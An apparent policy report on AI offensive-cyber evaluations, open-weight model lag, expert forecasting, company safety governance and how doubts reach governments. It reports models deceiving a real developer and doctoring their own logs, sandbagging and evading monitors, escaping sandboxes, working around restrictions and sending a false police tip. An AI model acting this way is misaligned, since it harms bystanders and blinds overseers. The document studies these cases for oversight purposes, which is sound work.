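An attack from outside has to get in, take control and avoid being stopped. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of getting into a typical company, always takes control once inside, and has a 50 percent chance of finishing before anyone stops it. It will then succeed 15 percent of the time. That makes it unreliable against any one company, but an attacker who tried 20 similar companies would have a 96 percent chance of compromising at least one. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, 20 attempts would cost about $3,400.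 (Only the cost comes from the test.)

The same reasoning explains two judgements by Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that might seem to conflict. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh warned against reading the test result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But according to Help Net Security, Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. Haigh noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may even have been more secure than many real ones.

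The conflict with Irregular's finding is harder to resolve. The two organisations tested different targets, and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. AISI's models also had extra access. If Irregular's targets were better protected, or its testers gave the model less time, both results could be correct. By the previous section's reasoning, the success in AISI's tests should count for more than the failure in Irregular's when judging whether GPT-6 Astra can defeat *some* hardened systems, though the failure suggests that it may not defeat all of them.

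### How far open-weight models lag behind

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, run it privately and try to remove its safeguards. Governments therefore want to know how soon such models will match the best ones that companies keep on their own servers. Published estimates range from about three to ten months.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a general index that combines many tests to find the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score. The best open-weight model in early December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By this measure, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

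The research group Epoch AI also tracks general ability, and found that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October estimate that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, that figure came from comparing another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi's weights were not yet public. The three-month and six-month figures can both be right because they differ in the ability measured, the models compared and the date.

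Even within cybersecurity, the lag depends on the task. In July AISI compared an earlier Chinese model, GLM-5.2, with older closed ones. It performed like a closed model from four months before on short hacking tasks, and like one from seven months before on long attacks against simulated networks. A further analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 tests of various abilities and found a longer lag on tests with secret questions. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are.

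| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 average | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on networks | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Secret tests | 8–10 months |

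The choice of lag estimate affects how long defenders think they have. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. An open-weight model with similar abilities is due in December if open-weight models are three months behind, in April 2027 if they are seven months behind, and in July 2027 if they are ten. Haigh used a lag of four to six months and expected such models "during 2027". For attacks on company networks, AISI's estimate of seven months and Epoch's of six to seven seem the best guides, because they come from the tests most similar to those attacks.

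The lag may change, though. AISI found that it was between six and ten months for earlier models and has since narrowed. Tom's Hardware reports that it could now widen to nine months, because Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips and American companies have made their models harder to copy. All these estimates also cover only released models, so the lag behind the best existing systems is probably longer.

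An older model can be dangerous too. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, but that lag gave Firefox users little protection against this kind of attack.

### The July testing incident

An incident in July 2026 raised the separate question of what models choose to do. AISI was testing how well two models could hack, and had given them internet access and turned off their cyber safeguards. According to Philenews' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, the incident began on 25 July, and researchers noticed unusual data transfers three days later. In 10 of the 122 test runs that AISI examined, the models had acted without permission against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these cases and OpenAI's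 GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 created several false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept a malicious update to popular software. When this failed, it edited the record of its earlier actions to make them look innocent. AISI said no harm resulted.

The model may have misunderstood its situation. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's written reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but the model apparently also concluded that the programmers were part of the test. If so, it was mistaken about who would be hurt, and a clear warning should have stopped it.

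Testers could check this by rerunning the scenario and telling the model that the target is a real person with no connection to the test. If the model still attacked just as often, a simple misunderstanding would be less likely. It would still be possible, because a model that suspects a test may not believe the testers.

The test lacked safeguards that might have blocked the attack, but their absence does not explain why the model was willing to deceive a stranger. According to Philenews, AISI had never before recorded such a serious unprompted attempt to deceive a real person. Other models had also attacked real targets during tests. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models reached the open internet during a controlled test and attacked another company. Anthropic had found that three of its models attacked three organisations in tests since April.

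If a newer model attacked less often in such a test, it might be better behaved or only better at spotting tests. Suppose a model attacks in 20 percent of runs when it identifies the situation as real and in 2 percent when it identifies it as a test. If it recognises half of all tests, testers will see attacks in 11 percent of runs. If a new version recognises 90 percent, the rate will fall to 3.8 percent, although its behaviour in real situations has not changed.

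Testers can look separately at the runs in which a model does not mention being tested, but this helps only if the model writes down its suspicions. They can also make tests more realistic, but in July a connection to the internet put real people at risk. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which made the test safer but less realistic.

### How well experts have forecast dangerous abilities

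Experts have mostly expected dangerous abilities to arrive later than they did. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The typical specialist put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most specialists did not expect an AI system to do so before 2030. Further testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, a few months after the survey began.

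The survey's forecast about AI ability was clear enough to check, and it was wrong by more than four years, but its forecast about epidemics may never be checkable. Ten years without such an epidemic would barely help to decide between an annual risk of 0.3 percent and one of 1.5 percent, because the chance of such a decade is 97 percent at the lower risk and still 86 percent at the higher.

More recent forecasts of AI hacking ability also predicted growth that was too slow. AISI estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks the model can complete alone. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security. They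 completed nearly all the longest tasks, so AISI was running out of tasks hard enough to measure them.

AISI also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, the institute had been raising its forecasts all year, and the models still overtook them. The setup error may have helped the models beat this forecast, since AISI was presumably predicting results on a harder test.

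These few forecasts come from only two fields, and they are not a random sample, because an ability that arrives early attracts more attention than one that arrives late. They cannot show how well calibrated the experts are, as thousands of scored judgements can. Still, all the errors were in the same direction, with abilities arriving earlier than forecast, even when the forecasters knew the latest results. A minister who hears that an ability is two years away should ask what would need to be ready if it arrived in six months.

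Forecasting an ability is also easier than forecasting harm, because harm depends on who wants to use the ability and who is trying to stop them. None of these results shows that experts underestimate actual attacks. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* gives projections of attacks to 2028, which someone could later check for accuracy.

### How this differs from intelligence on states

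Testers have some large advantages over intelligence analysts. They can run the same model twelve times, whereas the analysts who assessed Iraq's weapons in the autumn of 2002 could not repeat the events they were judging. Testers can also correct a mistake and try again, as AISI plans to do with its router. And they can publish their methods, so that outsiders can see that a test had no defenders even if the summary leaves this out.

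AI evaluators can even examine a rival country's systems directly. AISI could test GLM-5.2 because its Chinese developer had released the weights. Analysts estimating the range of a Chinese missile don't have that kind of access to the missile.

With closed models, however, testers depend on the developer, and AISI gets early access through voluntary agreements. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, AISI wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. The White House had also reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said that AISI was testing the latest generation, but warned against assuming such access is permanent "when you're reliant on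 someone else's technology". American analysts were in a similar position when a foreign intelligence service would not let them question Curveball.

Developers also assess their own models against thresholds they wrote. A company has a reason to find its model safe, because safeguards cost money and annoy customers. But high hacking scores are also good advertising for a model's capabilities, so the bias could go either way. Outside tests help most when the testers choose their own tasks and can publish without the company's approval.

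An AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test, much as states hide weapons from inspectors, but a model can do this without any plan to deceive. Unlike weapons inspectors, testers can read much of a model's reasoning, as AISI did after the July incident, and can repeat a scenario with one detail changed. The reasoning may be incomplete, but it is usually much easier to obtain than a foreign government's private deliberations.

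An AI assessment also goes out of date faster than a military one. In April 2026 the strongest model AISI had tested could take over a small, weakly defended network. By December two models could take over a hardened one. A country rarely changes that much in eight months, so an assessment of its army may still be useful after a year. An AI evaluation describes one version of a model with one set of tools, and a better version may come out before a minister has read the evaluation.

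A test of a model also cannot show who will use it or for what, so governments still need ordinary intelligence. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is "highly likely" (80 to 90 percent) to make hostile groups faster and more efficient, but unlikely to change their basic goals. AISI could not have got this figure from a cyber range, but it needed one to find that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed in all 12 runs, which the NCSC's reports on hostile groups could not have shown.

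## How doubts about AI systems reach companies and governments

AISI can show that a model takes over a simulated network, but the company that built the model decides whether to release it. The company's staff first summarise the test results and compare them with a threshold. Ministers usually learn of the result later, from a published report or from evaluators who had early access.

These summaries can omit doubts, as happens in intelligence work, and the testers often work for the company that wants to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry group's account of current practice, therefore recommends some separation between the teams that test models and those that build them, and clear accountability for acting on the results.

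### Who decides at the three companies

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), company experts draft a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods. The report and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They then send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the board's members.

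A tester's objection can therefore reach the board in writing, but only after the decision. However, if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the trust must approve the report before the company goes ahead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, points out that Anthropic can use these reports to warn that the risk from the whole industry is too high, even if Anthropic itself carries on. A minister should not assume that a company considers the overall risk low just because it has released a model.

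OpenAI staff put test results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how to read them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews this report and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying it. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The framework does not require the chair to report disagreement within the group, even if, for example, three of seven members thought a model had crossed a threshold.

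Neither framework requires the company to give a probability or confidence level with its conclusion. Both allow caveats, since OpenAI's report on safeguards should include "notable limitations" and Anthropic has to explain its reasoning.

Anthropic's external review is the closest equivalent to a dissenting footnote. Outside reviewers receive a nearly complete Risk Report and must explain any disagreement with its main claims. The trust must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic asks them to publish their views within 30 days. But a review is compulsory only if the trust requests one, or if the report both covers a model that could greatly speed up AI research and omits important information from its public version.

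Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company policies, an internal body must approve a written safety case before Google DeepMind can release a model widely. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes making "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the update as an improvement but its new governance section as thin, and finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. A minister could learn from such a process that someone had accepted a risk, but might not learn that someone else had objected.

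Anthropic's employees can anonymously report suspected violations of the company's own rules, and can choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives a quarterly summary of all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. In March, Anthropic (2026) also published a way for staff to ask informally whether something breaks the policy. OpenAI's employees can raise concerns about violations of its framework or about how the company applies it, and can request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation.

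These channels work best for reporting broken rules. A tester who believes the company followed every step but still reached the wrong conclusion has no violation to report. At Anthropic, that tester's best route is to comment on the draft.

### What the published reports tell readers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses the chance that the company's models have hidden aims their developers did not intend. It calls one such possibility "very unlikely" in its headings and uses terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" in the supporting claims. On the official US intelligence scale, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent, which would be alarming for a severe hidden flaw in a widely used system. Anthropic may mean far less than that, and a number would make its meaning clear. The report also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often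 than the company believes.

OpenAI's reports on GPT-6 Astra show how quickly a doubt can reach the public. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the "cannot rule out" finding on 7 August, the day after OpenAI reached it and a few days after the first results came in. By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence from expert-led assessments, in which Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company then treated the threshold as met and released the model two days later with new safeguards.

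OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, reported as the fifth of its seven points that the model's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. According to Forkast, the researchers Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams publicly expressed deep concern about this decline. The site describes their concern as internal dissent, but it is not known whether they objected before the release or, if they did, who heard them.

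In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could have misbehaved less, or the monitors could have missed more of its misbehaviour. If both models misbehaved in 2 percent of tasks, and the monitors caught 80 percent of Sol's cases but only 40 percent of Astra's, Astra would still get half as many flags. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better. In one test with production safeguards off, Sol tried to break into forbidden systems in 56 percent of cases, while Astra never did. But a reader who sees only the lower flag rate will be too confident that it shows better behaviour.

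When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it assessed the risk of dangerous behaviour by the model as low, after calling the corresponding risk "very low" in its June report on Mythos 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new model used files or passwords from outside its test environment in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But the new model was also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledged makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The British government's AISI and two other outside organisations, Frontier Design and METR, tested the model before its release, so the government had a source besides Anthropic's own summary.

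Outside evidence can also conflict with a company's finding. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the rate of AI progress. Shortly before the November release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that, given this estimate, Anthropic could not confidently conclude that its model was below the threshold.

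The best estimate is just below 2, but the upper end of the range is well above it, so it looks hard to rule out that the threshold has been crossed. However, METR's figure referred to a different internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two models close in ability. Anthropic's policy also distinguishes faster overall progress from more productive researchers, because doubling the work that goes into research need not double the results. A minister would need to know whether METR had measured overall progress or researcher productivity before concluding that METR and Anthropic disagreed.

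### Safeguards added before there was proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had not concluded that the model could. The safeguards included filters against questions about such weapons and better protection against theft of the model. In July 2025 OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a system that could use websites and carry out tasks. It treated the system as High in biological capability, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

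Several companies took such decisions that year (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it plans to comply with AI laws, confirms that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

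The table gives the main decisions since June 2026. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos.

| Date | Model | What the company concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Probably could not replace the rare experts needed for new biological or chemical weapons | Added safeguards anyway |
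| August | GPT-6 Astra | Could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| September | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Below the same weapons threshold, "with some uncertainty" | Kept the biological safeguards from Fable 5 |
| November | Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Still below the weapons threshold | Kept biological safeguards on Fable, but with about 40 percent fewer blocked requests |

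In June Anthropic called its finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and in September it again admitted some doubt. Readers can learn from either statement that the finding could be wrong, but not how likely that is.

### For and against "cannot rule out"

The best argument for requiring a company to add safeguards unless it can rule out danger is that weak tests then lead to more safeguards, which gives the company a reason to improve its tests. If a company adds safeguards only once tests show that a model is dangerous, weak tests make release easier. According to gentic.news, gaps in measurement therefore push companies towards finding that a model has not crossed a threshold.

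The quality of the tests is a concern. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence behind Anthropic's September finding on new weapons, points out that the finding depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such evaluations are slow to repeat for each new model. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for the new-weapons threshold in May.

The rule also works well for safeguards with small drawbacks, which are justified even when the probability of harm is low. A 5 percent chance that a model could help someone make a new disease would easily justify a filter on questions about viruses.

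One objection is that a company may never be able to rule anything out again. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 2 percent of the time. The table shows what a clean result means for three models, given how likely each seemed to have the ability before the test.

| Chance before the test | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 17% |
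| 80% | 45% |

The test is equally good in each row, but a clean result leaves more doubt as models improve. A rule requiring the chance to be below 5 percent would clear only the first model. Eventually every new model would fail it, so the rule would no longer distinguish the especially worrying ones.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It supplemented that judgement by publishing a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. Later that month it rewrote its policy. *Section 2*, a summary of the first evaluation under the new version, describes the policy as placing less emphasis on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on the overall risk. This approach is more realistic, but it gives the company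 more discretion and makes it harder for outsiders to show that the company broke a promise.

Another objection is that safeguards hinder legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85 percent because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. It kept the blocks on subjects such as virology and toxicology. If nothing else changed the rate, the August and November cuts together left about 9 percent of the original blocks. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt ordinary tasks, including network defense.

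Most of the filters' initial cost was therefore avoidable, which is a reason to build better filters rather than to wait. "Cannot rule out" is harder to defend as a trigger for expensive steps. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI had only a doubt about Astra, it paused just the internal work that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. That seems sensible, because a small chance of danger can justify a filter without justifying a halt. A company that uses the "cannot rule out" rule should still give its estimate of the chance of danger, so that readers can tell a routine precaution from a serious warning.

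### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. It describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

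Waiting is a particular problem because AI evaluations go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by 9 November, so a six-month study that began with the June release would have described a model two versions out of date.

Faster tests are also less thorough. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates the institute's change of name in February 2025, sorted the institute's evaluations into three tiers, from light automated tests that took a few days to intensive work that took several weeks. A minister who hears that AISI has tested a model should therefore ask how long the testing took. The institute advised against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, and thought the science too young for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe. Testing has improved since then, but Bengio and colleagues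 report that it has also become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

The *International AI Safety Report* does not recommend particular policies. Decision-makers can make the dilemma less severe by starting with measures that are easy to reverse. Anthropic could remove most of its biology blocks within about two months of release, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A government can therefore ask for more evidence before a company releases such a model than before it adds a filter. Decision-makers can also agree in advance which test result will lead to which measure, so that they don't have to start arguing about policy after the result arrives.

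Neither approach removes the dilemma. Temporary measures can last for years if officials fear blame for lifting them, and a rule written in advance may refer to a test that new models have made useless.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed several such incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

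The delay in detection and the delay in reporting need different remedies. A company cannot report an incident it has not detected, and single incidents are hard to find. If reviewers read a random 2 percent of a model's sessions, they have only a 2 percent chance of seeing an incident that happened once. If it happened in 100 sessions, their chance of seeing it at least once rises to 87 percent. Automatic monitors can read every session, but someone must first specify what they should flag.

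Once a company knows about such an incident, it can tell the people affected within hours. Anthropic's scaling policy would not have ensured this. It sends assessments to executives, the board, the trust, staff and sometimes outside reviewers, but has no step for telling an outsider who has received a model's false message. Anthropic called the impact of the incidents minimal, which is probably right for a tip that ended up as spam, but the police were better placed to judge. If they had believed the tip, they could have spent those two months investigating an innocent person.

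The police presumably had no way to know that an AI model had written the tip they received. Anthropic had the model's records but did not spot the problem in time. After the incidents, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which made them less realistic, a drawback AISI also accepted for Zero Energy.

### The dispute over cryptography research

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government, including the National Security Agency (NSA), about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. In December 2026 the NSA, which both breaks and protects codes, reportedly asked the two companies to pause this research. The New York Times reported that any further work was to be limited to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT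 reports*.

The companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Outsiders cannot check that last claim while the findings are secret. The companies may well be right, and publishing the details could create the danger they want to avoid. But "no immediate threat" could mean that an attack is years away, or only that nobody has built the tools yet. A bank deciding whether to replace its encryption this year needs to know which. The companies could give a rough date and a probability for an attack without describing the weaknesses.

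The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser replied in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

The case for a pause is that it would give the government time to judge the danger and replace weak systems while fewer people knew how to attack them. Its value depends on how soon someone else would find the same weaknesses. A rival with a 5 percent chance of finding them each month would have a 46 percent chance of finding them within a year. At that rate, a pause of a few weeks might be worthwhile if engineers used the time for repairs. A year's pause without repairs would leave the public with a nearly even chance of facing an attacker who knew about the weaknesses, and it would stop research that might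 have produced better codes.

The NSA may know how close other countries are, but it has an interest in codes that only it can break. The companies know what they found, but they have a commercial interest in continuing. A president or minister would need an adviser who has access to the secrets of both the NSA and the companies and has no stake in the outcome.

### What the law makes companies pass on

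New laws require AI companies to publish more about risk but do little to make them report disagreement about it. The table covers three state laws, a European code and a voluntary American agreement. The dates and main duties of the state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rule | Main duty | Effect on doubt and dissent |
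|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days | Protects staff who report serious dangers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | May bring news of incidents sooner, but not of disagreements |
| Illinois' SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Have an independent audit every year | Depends on what the auditors examine |
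| EU code of practice | Assess the risks and report why they are acceptable | Companies have to explain their reasoning and allow for uncertainty |
| White House accord of September 2026, voluntary | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor | Not yet clear |

California's law comes closest to providing a channel for dissent. Large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports with their directors. The law protects staff who have good reason to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. A tester who thinks there is a one in five chance that a model has crossed a threshold might not be protected, even though a decision-maker would want to know about that risk.

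The EU code does more to get companies to report uncertainty than to get them to report internal disagreement. OpenAI's governance framework, which is meant to meet the code, provides for safety margins and a written justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable, which must state foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. This resembles the rule that US intelligence analysts should name signs that would make an alternative more likely. The code also encourages companies to let staff challenge decisions about risk, but a company can do that without telling the authorities who objected or why.

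The reporting deadlines would not have helped much in Philadelphia. They start when a company learns of an incident, so they do not penalise slow detection. They also concern much more serious events than a false tip that police treat as spam. OpenAI's framework, written partly to comply with the California law, covers risks such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars of damage.

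Auditors could find doubts that were dropped before the report reached the chief executive by comparing it with the testers' original notes, but they might not make that comparison. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were sound. An auditor who checked only procedure could approve a report that left out every objection, as long as the required people had signed it.

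The White House has not decided what the external auditors will do. The accord gives Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX until 31 December 2026 to hire them, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. Those standards could still require companies to record disagreements among their testers and show the record to the auditor.
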